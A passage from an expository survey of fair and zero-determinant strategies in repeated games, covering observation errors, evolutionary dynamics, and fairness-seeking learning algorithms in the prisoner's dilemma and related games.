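A player using this strategy plays TFT after a round in which both players made the same move. After a round in which their moves differed, the player's next move depends on the round before that. If the moves matched in that earlier round, the player tosses a coin. If they differed in the same way as in the latest round, the player defects, and if they differed in the opposite way, the player cooperates.

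Extended TFT does not ensure equal payoffs, although Ueda calls the relation a kind of fairness condition. The three-round cycle that would exploit a two-round version of CAPRI also works against extended TFT, giving the opponent an average of 3.33 points and the user 1.67. The strategy also handles execution errors no better than TFT, although Ueda suggests that it may withstand them because it resembles TFT-ATFT and uses randomness. After an error, two extended TFT players are equally likely to end up in mutual cooperation or mutual defection, so they average 2 points when errors are rare.

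Ueda's "fickle TFT" does better on the first count. After a mismatch, its user copies the opponent with a probability that depends on the players' combined payoff in the round before the mismatch, and otherwise repeats their own move. This makes the user's leads average zero when each is weighted by the combined payoff in the previous round. The weight is lowest after mutual defection, but the user never cooperates then, so the opponent cannot take a lead at that weight. As a result, the opponent cannot come out ahead in the long run, though the user can. For example, an opponent who breaks off cooperation once and then cooperates gains 5 points and gives back 6 on average. Two fickle players also average only 2 points when mistakes are rare.

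*Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (2024) extends ZD strategies to memories of any length and proves that generalised versions of TFT and generous TFT are partner strategies. Longer memories therefore give ZD strategies a wider choice of relations to enforce, but this does not protect Ueda's two examples against mistakes.

### Misread moves

For a TFT player, misreading a move has the same effect as slipping, because a player who mistakes cooperation for defection defects in the next round. If a player misreads 1% of moves, the gap is therefore still at most 0.05 points per round, and two TFT players still fall into the same echo.

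Exact fairness is impossible for a ZD player who misreads moves. To stay level with an unconditional cooperator, the player must keep cooperating even when they mistake a cooperation for a defection. They can't tell such a mistake from a real defection, so they must also cooperate after real ones. By the same reasoning, a player who has defected must keep defecting whatever they see. The only strategy left is (1, 1, 0, 0), which repeats the player's own last move and ignores the opponent's.

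Mamiya and Ichinose (2019) proved that with observation errors, only ZD strategies and unconditional ones can force a linear relation between the payoffs. In their model, a player's points depend on their own move and on what they observed, so the points do not reveal a misreading. TFT still enforces a linear relation, but only if R + P = T + S, and the line is not the diagonal on which payoffs are equal. In an example with 10% misreadings, the TFT player gains 1.74 points for each point the opponent gains. In *Zero-determinant strategies under observation errors in repeated games* (2020), they extended the result to games that may end. They also showed that with errors, an extortionate player can fall behind, because the opponent earns more near mutual defection.

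Mamiya, Miyagawa and Ichinose (2021), in *Conditions for the existence of zero-determinant strategies under observation errors*, derived a formula for the smallest χ that a player can enforce. The table applies it to the running example, taking 3, 0, 5 and 1 as the average payoffs after accounting for misreadings.

| Chance of misreading a move | Smallest χ, endless game | Smallest χ, δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
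| 0 | 1 | 1.03 |
| 1% | 1.05 | 1.08 |
| 5% | 1.30 | 1.34 |
| 10% | 1.77 | 1.82 |
| 20% | 4.33 | 4.54 |

Above 2/7, or about 29%, a player cannot enforce any relation of this kind. *Linear algebraic structure of zero-determinant strategies in repeated games* (2018) finds that imperfect observation also generally leaves fewer ZD strategies available in games with more players and actions.

At low error rates, correcting for misreadings changes so little that a player who wants nearly equal payoffs could just as well use TFT. With a 1% chance of misreading in an endless game, the fastest-reacting strategy that enforces the smallest χ is (1, 0, 0.99, 0), which is almost TFT. This strategy's payoff line crosses the diagonal near 2 points, so the user does slightly better than the opponent above that level and slightly worse below it.

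Misreadings are a bigger problem for friendly rivals, which Murase and Baek designed to withstand execution errors. Suppose two CAPRI players are cooperating and Ben mistakes one of Ann's cooperations for a defection. He defects to punish her, and Ann, who did nothing wrong, punishes him in return. They now remember different histories, so neither recognises the other's moves as part of a recovery. Under CAPRI's rules, Ben defects again, and from the next round both players defect. A single further misreading does not restore cooperation. Generous TFT and WSLS players recover from a misread move, but opponents can beat them.

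## Whether natural selection favours fair strategies

In an evolving population, a strategy spreads or dies out according to its average payoff over all its matches, including those against itself. A fair player ties with every opponent, but the opponents may earn more when they play each other, so equal payoffs within each match do not guarantee that a fair strategy will spread.

### How the models work

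Most models follow a fixed number of players, N, who each play the repeated game with everyone else. From time to time, one randomly chosen player looks at another and copies that player's strategy with probability

1/(1 + e^(−sD)),

where D is how much more the other player earns on average and s is the strength of selection. With s = 1, the chance of copying someone who earns 1 point more is 73%, and the chance of copying someone who earns 1 point less is 27%. Copying can represent imitation or, in biology, the replacement of one organism by another's offspring. Occasionally a player switches to a random strategy instead, which counts as a mutation.

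If mutations are rare, each new strategy either takes over the population or disappears before the next one arrives. Under neutral drift, where a mutant always earns the same as everyone else, it takes over with probability 1/N, because each of the N players is equally likely to be the one whose strategy survives. Selection favours a mutant whose chance of taking over is above 1/N and opposes one whose chance is below it. In models of infinite populations, chance plays no role, and a strategy's share grows when its payoff is above the population average and shrinks when it is below.

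### What can replace a fair strategy

Suppose that all residents use the same fair strategy, open with cooperation and never make mistakes. They earn R from each other. A mutant who meets a resident earns some payoff x, and so does the resident. When 2R exceeds T + S, two players cannot average more than R each, so x is at most R. Two mutants who meet each other cannot average more than R either. If i of the N players are mutants, a resident's payoffs, added up over all N − 1 opponents, therefore exceed a mutant's by at least

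(N − 2i)(R − x).

A lone mutant never earns more than the residents. Mutants can earn more than residents only once they make up more than half of the population, and only if they cooperate better with each other than with residents, so they must first spread while earning less. In the copying process, this early disadvantage always at least cancels the later advantage, so no mutant takes over with a probability above 1/N, however strong selection is.

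Unconditional cooperators have a chance of exactly 1/N of taking over, because they earn R from the residents and from each other. Defectors can exploit them once they are common. In the running example, a defector earns 5 points from an unconditional cooperator and 1 from a TFT player, while everyone else earns 3. Defectors therefore spread when more than half of the population cooperates unconditionally.

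In a population of two, the mutant plays only the resident, and a fair player always ties. So any strategy replaces a fair one with probability 1/2, and a fair strategy replaces any other with the same probability.

Stewart and Plotkin call a strategy robust if, when selection is weak, no mutant can replace it in a population of N with a probability above 1/N. They found that a generous ZD strategy in the donation game is robust if χ is at most (2N − 1)/(N + 1). This limit is 1.25 for N = 3, 1.73 for N = 10 and 1.97 for N = 100, and it never exceeds 2. Robust strategies of this kind are therefore only moderately generous, since the user's payoff falls short of R by at most twice as much as the opponent's.

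TFT has χ = 1, which satisfies this inequality at every population size, yet Stewart and Plotkin class it as not robust. The inequality applies only when residents earn R from each other. Two generous players always earn R in the long run, but two fair players may earn less, depending on their opening moves and any mistakes. TFT is therefore robust only among players who open with cooperation and never make mistakes.

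A tiny amount of forgiveness removes this problem. In *Evolutionary processes that resolve cooperative dilemmas*, LaPorte, Wang and colleagues (2025) note that repeated games have equilibria ranging from full defection to full cooperation, so the outcome depends on the details of mutation and selection. They consider many rules for choosing between a resident strategy and a random challenger, based on how each does against itself and against the other. In the supplement, they prove that (1, ε, 1, ε), which is TFT with a very small chance ε of forgiving a defection, is stable under a broad range of these rules. Because this strategy is nearly fair, the resident and the challenger earn almost the same from each other. Under a rule that treats them symmetrically, the choice therefore depends on how well each does against its own kind, where the resident earns R.

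### Whether a fair strategy can invade

Nakamura and Ueda write that in two-player games, a fair ZD strategy can invade any other strategy by neutral drift and can therefore succeed in evolution. We can test this claim with the same comparison. A lone fair mutant earns x from every resident. Each resident also earns x from the mutant, but earns y from each of the N − 2 other residents. The mutant is therefore neutral only if x = y. If y is larger, selection acts against it from the start.

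The claim holds against unconditional defectors, since x and y are both 1. It also holds against extortioners, who likewise earn 1 from each other and from a fair player, and against equalizers, who give everyone the same payoff. Against defectors, TFT does better than a neutral mutant as soon as it has a second user, because two TFT players earn 3 from each other. With N = 100 and s = 1, its chance of taking over is about 10%, compared with 1% for a neutral mutant. (If the game may end, a lone TFT player starts at a small disadvantage because of the first round.)

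The claim fails in a large population whose members recognise each other. Suppose the residents defect in round 1 and cooperate from then on with anyone who does the same, but defect forever against everyone else. They earn 3 from each other in the long run. They detect a TFT player in round 1 if it opens with cooperation, and in round 2 if it opens with defection, because every memory-one fair strategy defects after mutual defection. Either way, the TFT player earns 1. In a population of 100 with one TFT player, the residents average 2.98, so TFT has almost no chance of spreading. TFT could win only if it started with about half of the population, because residents and TFT players each earn 3 from their own kind and 1 from the other.

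Recognition of this kind does well in simulations. *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms* (2017) measured how often a single newcomer takes over a small population of identical players. In a population of three, the most successful strategy was CS, which uses its opening moves as a handshake. It took over with an average probability of 0.45, compared with 0.33 for a neutral mutant. CS also did well in larger populations, but Grudger, the trigger strategy that came second, did not.

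Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, tagged the players using an equalizer set at 2 points, so that they could recognise and cooperate with each other and equalize only against everyone else. This strategy drives out unconditional defectors if it starts with more than 20% of the population. If the defectors learn to recognise and cooperate with their own kind too, the threshold rises to 69%. Whichever strategy is common at the start, fair or not, then has a large advantage.

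### A step out of defection

A fair strategy's ability to enter a population of defectors matters even if another strategy soon replaces it. The table gives the rounded percentage of time that a population of 100 spends with each strategy. The calculation uses the payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, with s = 1 and rare mutations that are equally likely to produce any listed strategy. Generous TFT forgives one defection in ten.

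| Strategies available | Mistakes | Defectors | Unconditional cooperators | TFT | Generous TFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT and the two unconditional strategies | None | 9% | 1% | 90% | – |
| The same | Rare | 80% | 8% | 13% | – |
| The same, plus generous TFT | Rare | 10% | 1% | 1% | 88% |
| Generous TFT and the two unconditional strategies | Rare | 18% | 1% | – | 81% |

Tit-for-tat dominates the population when players make no mistakes. Rare mistakes lower the average payoff of two tit-for-tat players from 3 to 2.25. A single unconditional cooperator then has a 52% chance of taking over a tit-for-tat population, compared with 1% without mistakes, and defectors soon replace the cooperators.

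When generous TFT is available, it mostly replaces TFT, and the population spends less than 1% of its time using TFT. Yet removing TFT raises the time spent in defection from 10% to 18%. Generous players earn less than the defectors around them until there are eight generous players. TFT players don't have this disadvantage, so they often take over first, and generous players then replace them.

Larger simulations follow the same sequence. *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a review, describes a population of players who react only to the opponent's last move and occasionally depart from their rule. Defectors at first eliminate almost everyone, but a few near-TFT players survive by cooperating with each other and then multiply. These players cooperate with probability 0.99 after cooperation and 0.01 after defection. More forgiving strategies then replace them one after another, keeping the first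 probability at 0.99 but raising the second to 0.08, then 0.15, and so on. With the running payoffs, players stop becoming more forgiving when they forgive about one defection in three. They could forgive almost half of all defections before defectors could invade.

*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* reports a similar effect for WSLS in the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. If defection and WSLS are the only strategies, the population mostly defects, whatever its size, because a lone WSLS player keeps returning to cooperation against defectors. Adding TFT lets the population leave defection by neutral drift, after which WSLS replaces TFT. This replacement depends on mistakes or mismatched opening moves, since TFT and WSLS players would otherwise cooperate and earn equal payoffs.

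Extortioners can also act as catalysts. Like TFT players, they are neutral among defectors, and in a direct contest WSLS always earns more than they do if the population is larger than 1 + χ. Fairness alone therefore does not explain TFT's role as a catalyst. Both strategies respond to cooperation, and neither loses to a defector in the long run. TFT players have the further advantage that they do well with each other.

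### Where evolution ends

When a model allows many strategies, its outcome depends on how large the population is and on how mutants differ from their parents.

Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013), in *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, studied mutations that slightly change either χ or the baseline O, the payoff that users of the strategy earn from each other. Suppose a mutant in a population of N players raises O by a small amount h. In each match between them, the mutant gains h/(χ + 1) and the resident gains χh/(χ + 1). The mutant plays N − 1 residents, while each resident meets the mutant once, so the mutant earns more than the residents if N − 1 is greater than χ. The baseline then rises until everyone cooperates. If χ is greater than N − 1, it falls until everyone defects. A nearly fair strategy has χ close to 1, so it moves towards cooperation in any population larger than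 two.

When everyone has the same baseline, small changes in χ do not affect payoffs, so selection in this model moves a population from extortion to generosity without making its strategies any more or less even-handed. The population does not stay generous permanently, because overly forgiving players, who earn R like everyone else, can drift in and open the way to defectors. Extortioners then drift in among the defectors, and the cycle starts again. When Hilbe and colleagues excluded all strategies close to extortion, average payoffs fell at every population size, and large populations almost never reached cooperation.

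In their paper on the geometry of ZD strategies, Chen and colleagues instead let the probabilities of cooperating change in small steps, again with the payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1. Every equalizer is a rest point of their equations, because no opponent of an equalizer can improve their own payoff. For example, the earlier extortionate strategy with χ = 3, (0.692, 0, 0.538, 0), stops changing at about (0.65, 0.03, 0.57, 0.26), where it is an equalizer that holds opponents at 1.86 points. In the previous model, an extortioner with χ = 3 would have reached full cooperation in any population larger than four.

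Extortioners that start closer to fairness can avoid the equalizers. For example, the strategy (0.98, 0.50, 0.47, 0), with χ = 1.1, ends up as the generous strategy (1, 0.53, 0.51, 0.08). For exactly fair strategies the equations give zero divided by zero, as Press and Dyson's formula does for two TFT players. Extortioners very close to the fair line become less likely at first to cooperate after mutual cooperation, while strategies on the other side of the line, with a baseline above 2.5, become more likely to.

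Adami and Hintze allowed much larger and more frequent mutations. They started with the equalizer (0.99, 0.97, 0.02, 0.01), which averages 2.45 points when it plays WSLS, while WSLS averages 2. But two WSLS players earn 3 each when they play each other, and WSLS eliminated the equalizer however common the equalizer was at the start. In further simulations, each probability had a 1% chance of being replaced by a random number whenever a player reproduced. After 50,000 updates, the equalizer's descendants had evolved into what Adami and Hintze call a "general cooperator", roughly (0.94, 0.23, 0.27, 0.42), which cooperates almost half the time after mutual defection. Without mutations, the equalizer would have beaten this strategy by 2.125 points to 2.11, so the outcome depended on the mutation rate.

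Adami and Hintze also count TFT as a trivial extortioner with χ = 1. They argue that no extortioner with a finite χ is stable, because two extortioners playing each other earn only P. This argument does not apply to TFT, because two TFT players who open with cooperation earn R unless one makes a mistake.

| Study | Population | Strategies | Where evolution ends | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
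| Adami and Hintze | 1,024 | All memory-one | A forgiving cooperator | Frequent, large mutations |
| *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* | Various | All memory-one | WSLS-like strategies, but extortion also does well with up to about 10 players | Population size |
| Stewart and Plotkin | 100 | ZD only | Generosity | More than two players, and only ZD strategies |
| Hilbe and colleagues | Various | All that enforce a linear payoff relation | Mostly generosity in large populations, defection or extortion in small ones | Population size relative to χ |
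| Chen and colleagues | Infinite | ZD only | Equalizers or generosity | Small changes in the probabilities |

Stewart and Plotkin also ran simulations with all memory-one strategies. Except in very small populations, players spent over 100 times as long near the robust generous strategies as they would have by chance. This is good evidence that selection favours generosity, but it does not rule out that selection favours nearly fair strategies. The robust set includes strategies with χ only slightly above 1, which are almost identical to fair ones, and the simulations included time spent at any strategy within a short distance of the set.

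Evolution does not end with exact fairness in any of the five studies, for fairly consistent reasons. A fair strategy does no better than more forgiving cooperators when everyone cooperates, and it does worse than they do when mistakes occur. Its advantage is that it can enter populations of defectors without losing. Fair strategies therefore matter in evolution mainly because they help a population move from defection to more forgiving cooperation. They are the endpoint only under narrower conditions, such as error-free play with few alternative strategies.

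### Two populations

The outcome can be much less equal if the two players in a match come from separate populations, such as hosts and the microbes that live inside them. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* includes a simulation of 80 hosts with 25 symbionts each. When both species evolved at the same rate, both ended up defecting. When the symbionts evolved 500 times faster, they soon adapted to whatever their hosts did, which benefited them at first. In the long run, however, the hosts evolved extortion and took more than 90% of the gains from cooperation.

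Biologists call this advantage of the slower-evolving species the Red King effect. Extortion succeeds here because extortioners never play each other. Having to do so is their main weakness in a single population. A fair host would also give its symbionts a reason to cooperate, but would keep a smaller share.

*Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game* (Mandal, Patra and Chakraborty, 2026) also uses two populations, but defines "fair" as an equal split. In its game, an offerer proposes either half of a sum or a very small part of it, and an accepter demands one or the other. Both get nothing if the demand exceeds the offer. In a single round, only the unequal split is evolutionarily stable.

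Repetition can protect the equal split. Below a critical expected game length, the equal split survives if both sides copy their partner's last move, as tit-for-tat players do. Above that length, the offerers still copy, but the accepters always demand half. The model therefore supports reciprocity as a way to maintain equal division, but it does not test strategies that equalise payoffs against every opponent.

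### Larger groups

In a public goods game, a few fair players have much less effect on defectors. Because fair players match the others' contributions, a single member who never contributes eventually causes everyone to stop contributing, and all earn the same low payoff. Fair players therefore gain nothing from each other unless they fill the whole group. When they make up half of a large population, a fair player's partner in a two-player game is also fair half the time, but in a group of ten, the other nine are all fair only once in 512 times.

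Chen, Wu and Wang (2021), in *Evolutionary dynamics of zero-determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer games*, studied generous and extortionate strategies in such groups. They found that, when mutations are small, populations move towards generosity if χ is below (n − 1)/(n − 2), where n is the group size, and towards extortion if χ is above that value. They also matched a nearly fair generous strategy, with χ = 1.1, against unconditional defectors, with a 0.1% chance of mistakes.

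| Group size | Highest χ that leads to generosity | Population needed for the generous strategy to dominate defectors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | No limit | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 1.33 | 12 |
| 10 | 1.13 | None found up to 1,000 |

In the middle column, selection favours near-fair strategies, since larger groups leave less room for departures from equal payoffs. In the last column, however, defectors eliminate the generous strategy in groups of ten, even though χ = 1.1 is still below the limit. The results differ because the first concerns small changes among players who all use ZD strategies, whereas the second requires players to build cooperation among others who never contribute.

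When any memory-one strategy can appear, cooperation still evolves in small groups if contributions bring a high enough return. *State-clustering method of payoff computation in repeated multiplayer games* (2021) found that the strategies players then used were, on average, closer to generous ZD strategies than to All-or-None. Under All-or-None, the group version of WSLS, a player contributes only if everyone made the same choice in the previous round.

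### Neighbours and small groups

In the models so far, players mix freely with the rest of their population. *Evolution of extortion in structured populations* (2014) instead places unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors and extortioners on a network where they play only with their neighbours. Extortioners can act as a "Trojan horse" for cooperation because they can arise among defectors, and cooperators do better beside them than beside defectors. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, a cooperator loses 1 point a round against a defector but earns 1.14 against an extortioner with χ = 2. The model includes no fair strategy, so it doesn't test whether TFT would help cooperation more, but a cooperator would earn 2 points a round with a TFT neighbour.

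Dividing the population into small groups has a larger effect on strategies with longer memories. Murase and Baek (2023), in *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity*, simulated the donation game with deterministic strategies and one mistake per million moves. In a single mixed population, friendly rivals such as CAPRI, which cooperate with each other and never let an opponent get ahead, rarely evolved. Even when players could remember three rounds, friendly rivals made up only about one in a thousand. Large populations with a high benefit from cooperation favoured other cooperative strategies, and small populations or low benefits favoured rivals that mostly defected.

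The result changed when Murase and Baek divided the population into 1,000 pairs. Each player played only with their partner but occasionally copied someone from another pair. To take over a pair, a strategy must not lose to the partner. To spread to other pairs, its users must earn a high payoff together. Among memory-one strategies, WSLS meets only the second requirement and unconditional defection meets only the first, so the two coexisted and cooperation stayed at an intermediate level. TFT fails the second requirement because mistakes lower the payoff when two TFT players meet. When strategies could use three rounds of memory, friendly rivals became the most common type and cooperation reached nearly 100%, even when the benefit was only slightly larger than the cost.

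Like fair strategies, friendly rivals can be replaced by drift, because other cooperative strategies can earn as much as they do. Frequent mutation helped friendly rivals because it kept introducing strategies that exploited these other cooperators, which were more vulnerable. Friendly rivals remained dominant when mutations made up more than about one in a thousand of the occasions when a pair either received a mutant or copied from another pair.

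Murase and Baek compare friendly rivals to people who dislike having less than others but do not mind having more. A fair strategy rules out both kinds of inequality. In these simulations, selection favoured strategies that protect a player from falling behind, but it did not act against getting ahead.

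## Learning algorithms that aim for equal payoffs

Players in the evolutionary models mostly change strategy by copying someone else. They can also learn on their own, by trying small changes to their strategy and keeping the ones that work. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022) simulated pairs of such learners in the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. Both players start with random memory-one strategies. At each step, one player considers a new strategy in which each probability of cooperating differs from its current value by at most 0.1. A selfish learner adopts the new strategy if it earns more against the opponent's current strategy. A run ends when neither player has changed strategy for 10,000 steps.

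About 6% of the 100,000 runs between two selfish learners ended in mutual cooperation, and almost all the others ended in mutual defection. The two learners' payoffs were nearly always equal, but usually at 0 points each instead of 1. A selfish learner usually does better against a fair player, because the fair player keeps rewarding cooperation. Two selfish learners both keep changing their strategies, and if both come to defect unconditionally, they stay there because neither can gain by changing alone.

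### Closing the gap and raising the total

McAvoy and colleagues compared selfish learning with a rule they call fairness-mediated team learning. A fairness-seeking learner of this kind has two objectives:

- efficiency, which means raising the total payoff, π_X + π_Y;
- fairness, which means reducing the gap, |π_X − π_Y|.

At each step, the learner picks one of the two at random and adopts the new strategy only if it improves on that objective. The probability of picking efficiency is

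ω = exp(−(π_X − π_Y)²/(2σ²)),

where σ is the learner's tolerance for inequality. For the donation game σ was 0.1. The learner then always pursues efficiency when payoffs are equal, but does so only 61% of the time when the gap is 0.1 points, 14% at 0.2 and 1% at 0.3.

Replacing one of the two selfish learners with a fairness-seeking one raised the share of runs that ended in full cooperation from 6% to more than 99%. When both players start out defecting, both earn 0, so there is no gap between their payoffs and the fairness-seeking learner, X, tries to raise the total. Each time X cooperates, it loses 1 point and the selfish learner, Y, gains 2. This raises the total by 1, so X adopts strategies that cooperate occasionally, even though they lower its own payoff. But cooperating also widens the gap by 3 points each time. X becomes equally likely to try to raise the total or narrow the gap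 when the gap reaches about 0.12 points, which happens when X cooperates in about 4% of rounds.

While Y always defects, it makes no difference how X would respond to a cooperation. The two probabilities that describe this response change more or less at random when X adopts a new strategy for other reasons, and at some point they become high enough for Y to gain by cooperating. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, give a simple threshold for players who react only to the opponent's last move. If X's probability of cooperating is higher by r after Y cooperates than after Y defects, each extra cooperation lowers Y's payoff by c and brings back br on average, so Y gains if r is greater than c/b. With b = 2 and c = 1, the threshold is 1/2. Once r is above the threshold, Y's selfish changes make Y more cooperative, and both payoffs rise.

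McAvoy and colleagues found that pairs with one fairness-seeking learner reliably escaped mutual defection at every benefit-to-cost ratio they tried, whereas pairs of selfish learners never did.

A learner needs to aim for both fairness and efficiency, meaning a high total payoff. A learner that aimed only for fairness got equal payoffs, but often through a lot of defection. One that aimed only for efficiency tended to cooperate unconditionally, and the selfish opponent exploited it in most runs. A learner that combined fairness with its own payoff, instead of the total, did about as badly as a selfish one.

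A fairness-seeking learner doesn't necessarily end up with a fair strategy. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021), the preprint of the same paper, reports that the final strategies varied widely and mainly had in common that players always cooperated after mutual cooperation (p_CC = 1). The learner has equalised payoffs with one opponent, and a new opponent might get ahead until the learner adapts again.

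The learner also needs more information than a TFT player. It must judge whether a change of strategy would raise the total or reduce the gap, which depends on both players' payoffs. McAvoy and colleagues point out that it needs to know only the direction of these effects, not their size. They tuned σ separately for each game, but a single value of 0.25 gave similar results in their main examples.

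### Games where taking turns is best

The preprint covers eight types of game. In the table, an outcome is efficient if the players' total payoff is about as high as possible. The last column applies to two selfish learners. With one fairness-seeking learner, payoffs were equal in more than 99% of runs in every game.

| Game | R, S, T, P | Efficient, two selfish learners | Efficient, one fairness-seeking learner | Equal payoffs, two selfish learners |
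|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donation game | 1, −1, 2, 0 | 6% | >99% | >99% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, taking turns is best | 3, −1, 9, 0 | 5% | >99% | >99% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, S + T < 2P | 4, 0, 5, 3 | 3% | 20% | >99% |
| Stag hunt, S + T > 2P | 5, 1, 4, 2 | 63% | 90% | >99% |
| Stag hunt, S + T < 2P | 4, 0, 3, 2 | 38% | 60% | >99% |
| Snowdrift | 3, 0, 4, −1 | 25% | 98% | 27% |
| Snowdrift, taking turns is best | 3, 0, 9, −1 | >99% | >99% | 22% |
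| Hero game | 1, 3, 2, 0 | >99% | >99% | 32% |

In the second game, the players together get 8 points when only one cooperates and 6 when both do, so the learner's efficiency objective favours rounds with a single cooperator. If the same player cooperated every time, the gap between their payoffs would be large, so only taking turns satisfies both objectives. The learner finds this pattern without comparing R with the average of S and T. In another example, with payoffs of 1, 2, 0.5 and 0, two selfish learners almost always settled on steady cooperation and got 1 point each. When one learner was fairness-seeking, they almost always took turns and averaged 1.25 points each.

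The last two rows are the only ones where the two rules differ only in fairness. In the hero game, the players do best when they choose different moves, and the one who cooperates gets 3 points while the other gets 2. Two selfish learners easily learn to choose different moves, but they often settle into fixed roles. A fairness-seeking learner gets the players to take turns in the two roles, which gives each an average of 2.5 points and leaves the total unchanged.

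The rule does least well when S + T is less than 2P, the condition that also trapped some selfish learners at mutual defection in Mirani and McAvoy's simulations. In such games, a player who starts to cooperate alone lowers the players' total payoff, so even a fairness-seeking learner has no reason to try. Two fairness-seeking learners are less likely to end up at mutual defection, but they can't escape it once they do.

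Equal payoffs may not be fair when the players are unequal, so these games need a different objective. In the preprint's donation game with benefits of 2 and 5, the original rule still improved on selfish learning, but it aimed for equality. A modified learner compares the payoffs with those the players would get if they swapped strategies, and more than 99% of its runs ended with outcomes that were efficient and fair by this standard.

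### Which learning rule spreads

If learning fairly makes both players better off, the fair learning rule might spread. McAvoy and colleagues tested this with a population in which some players learn selfishly and others seek fairness. Players meet at random, stay with the same partner for n learning steps, and then receive the payoffs from their current strategies. Learning rules with above-average payoffs become more common.

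The number n determines how fast rules change relative to strategies. If n is small, players judge a rule after only a few changes of strategy. If it is large, they judge it by where it eventually leads. In the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, the results were as follows:

- With fewer than about 20 steps, selfish learning took over.
- With between about 20 and 60 steps, either rule could win, depending on how common it was at the start.
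- With more than about 60 steps, fairness-seeking took over from any starting share. In simulations where learning ran to completion, one player in a thousand was enough.

At first, a fairness-seeking learner loses points by cooperating before its partner does, so seeking fairness looks like a mistake if payoffs are compared early. In the long run, though, two selfish learners average less than 0.1 points a round because they so rarely cooperate, whereas a fairness-seeking learner and a selfish partner get almost 1 point each. On average, selfish learners earned at least as much as their fairness-seeking partners in every game. Selfish learning still died out because success depended on a learner's average payoff across all its partners, not on whether it earned more than each of them. TFT won Axelrod's tournaments for the same reason, even though it never outscored an opponent in a match.

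Selection here favours a higher total payoff, not equality. In the hero game, two selfish learners already get the highest possible total, though they often split it unequally. Over many matches, the fairness-seeking rule has no advantage because each player sometimes gets the larger share. With a shorter horizon, selfish learning does better because it reaches an efficient outcome sooner.

The result also comes from a contest between only two rules. A third rule might exploit fairness-seeking learners and so change the outcome, but the simulations give no evidence either way.

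### When selfish learners cooperate anyway

Selfish learners can sometimes learn to cooperate without a fairness-seeking partner. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 selfish learners who all played each other in the donation game, with b = 2c. Each learner had one probability of cooperating after its partner cooperated and another for after its partner defected, and kept adjusting both in whichever direction raised its average payoff fastest. When everyone learned at the same speed, the whole population ended up defecting. When some learned up to 39 times as fast as others, with the average speed unchanged, the population ended up playing generous TFT and forgave about half of all defections.

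In both cases, players quickly stopped forgiving defections. The outcome then depended on how many still returned cooperation. Among slow learners, enough players still did so to make cooperation profitable again, because they had not yet had time to stop. The population then moved to TFT and from there to generous TFT. Evolving populations escaped defection by the same route, but here players never copied each other.

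Equal payoffs can also arise between learners that do not aim for them. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, describe a study of two Q-learners in the prisoner's dilemma. A Q-learner estimates how much each action will earn in each situation and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. The pair cooperated, using a strategy similar to WSLS, when both gave enough weight to past experience and to future payoffs. Neither player's strategy guaranteed equal payoffs. Payoffs were nearly equal for most settings, but became very unequal near the boundary between settings that led to cooperation and those that led to defection.

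### The enforcer's condition

A fairness-seeking learner adapts to one opponent at a time. In their 2025 paper on games with changing payoffs, McAvoy and colleagues designed a learner, called an enforcer, that instead looks for a single strategy to use against everyone. They adapted the paper's coin game from earlier work by Lerer and Peysakhovich.

An enforcer could not try out a strategy against every possible opponent and wait for the long-run payoffs. Their theorem gives it something easier to check, a condition on two successive rounds. Let L(x, y) be player X's lead in a round where X chooses x and the opponent chooses y. X's strategy is fair if there is some function ψ, which assigns a value to each of X's moves, such that

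L(x, y) = ψ(x) − δE[ψ(x′)] − (1 − δ)E[ψ(x₀)]

for every x and y. Here x′ is X's next move, x₀ is X's first move, and E stands for the average over X's random choices.

The proof uses another telescoping sum. We average both sides over the whole game, weighting round t by (1 − δ)δᵗ. The δψ(x′) from each round cancels the ψ(x) from the next, leaving only the first round's ψ multiplied by 1 − δ, which the equation's last term cancels. X's average lead is therefore zero, whatever the opponent does. The same argument covers every other linear relation between the payoffs if απ_X + βπ_Y + γ replaces the lead.

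For TFT in an endless game, the condition is Dimou and McAvoy's rule with the signs reversed. In the running example, ψ is 5 for a defection and 0 for a cooperation. One can think of ψ as X's own contribution to the lead. An opponent who defects gains 5 points on X, and X's next move wins them back. For the slower fair strategies, (1, 1 − k, k, 0), ψ is 5/k for a defection, because X takes longer to respond.

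If payoffs change from round to round, ψ can depend on the state of the game as well as on X's move. In the coin game with b = 1 and c = 2, when X owns the coin, X leads by 1 point if the opponent leaves it alone and trails by 1 if the opponent tries to take it. When the opponent owns the coin, X trails by 1 if X leaves it alone and leads by 1 if X tries to take it. The condition holds for TFT if ψ is 0 when X owns the coin, −1 when X leaves the opponent's coin alone and 1 when X tries to take it.

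### Learning the strategy from play

Earlier work mostly solved equations like this one to find suitable strategies. An enforcer learns both the strategy and ψ from experience. After each round, it works out how far the two sides of the condition are apart:

cost = |L(x, y) − ψ(x) + δE[ψ(x′)] + (1 − δ)E[ψ(x₀)]|.

Suppose ψ already has the values 5 and 0, δ is 0.99, and X usually opens with cooperation. If X cooperates with probability 0.4 after being exploited, the average value of its next move is 3 and the loss function is about 2. X can reduce the loss function by lowering this probability.

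The algorithm uses two neural networks, one for the strategy and one for ψ, and works like this:

1. Start both networks with random parameters.
2. Choose an opponent and draw the length of the game at random, with continuation probability δ.
3. After each round, adjust both networks slightly in the direction that lowers the cost.
4. When the game ends, replace the opponent but keep both networks, and go back to step 2.

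McAvoy and colleagues compare this to actor-critic methods in reinforcement learning, where one network chooses actions and another estimates how much those actions will earn. But ψ does not estimate future earnings, and the cost takes no account of how much X earns. An enforcer only tries to make the payoffs satisfy the chosen relation.

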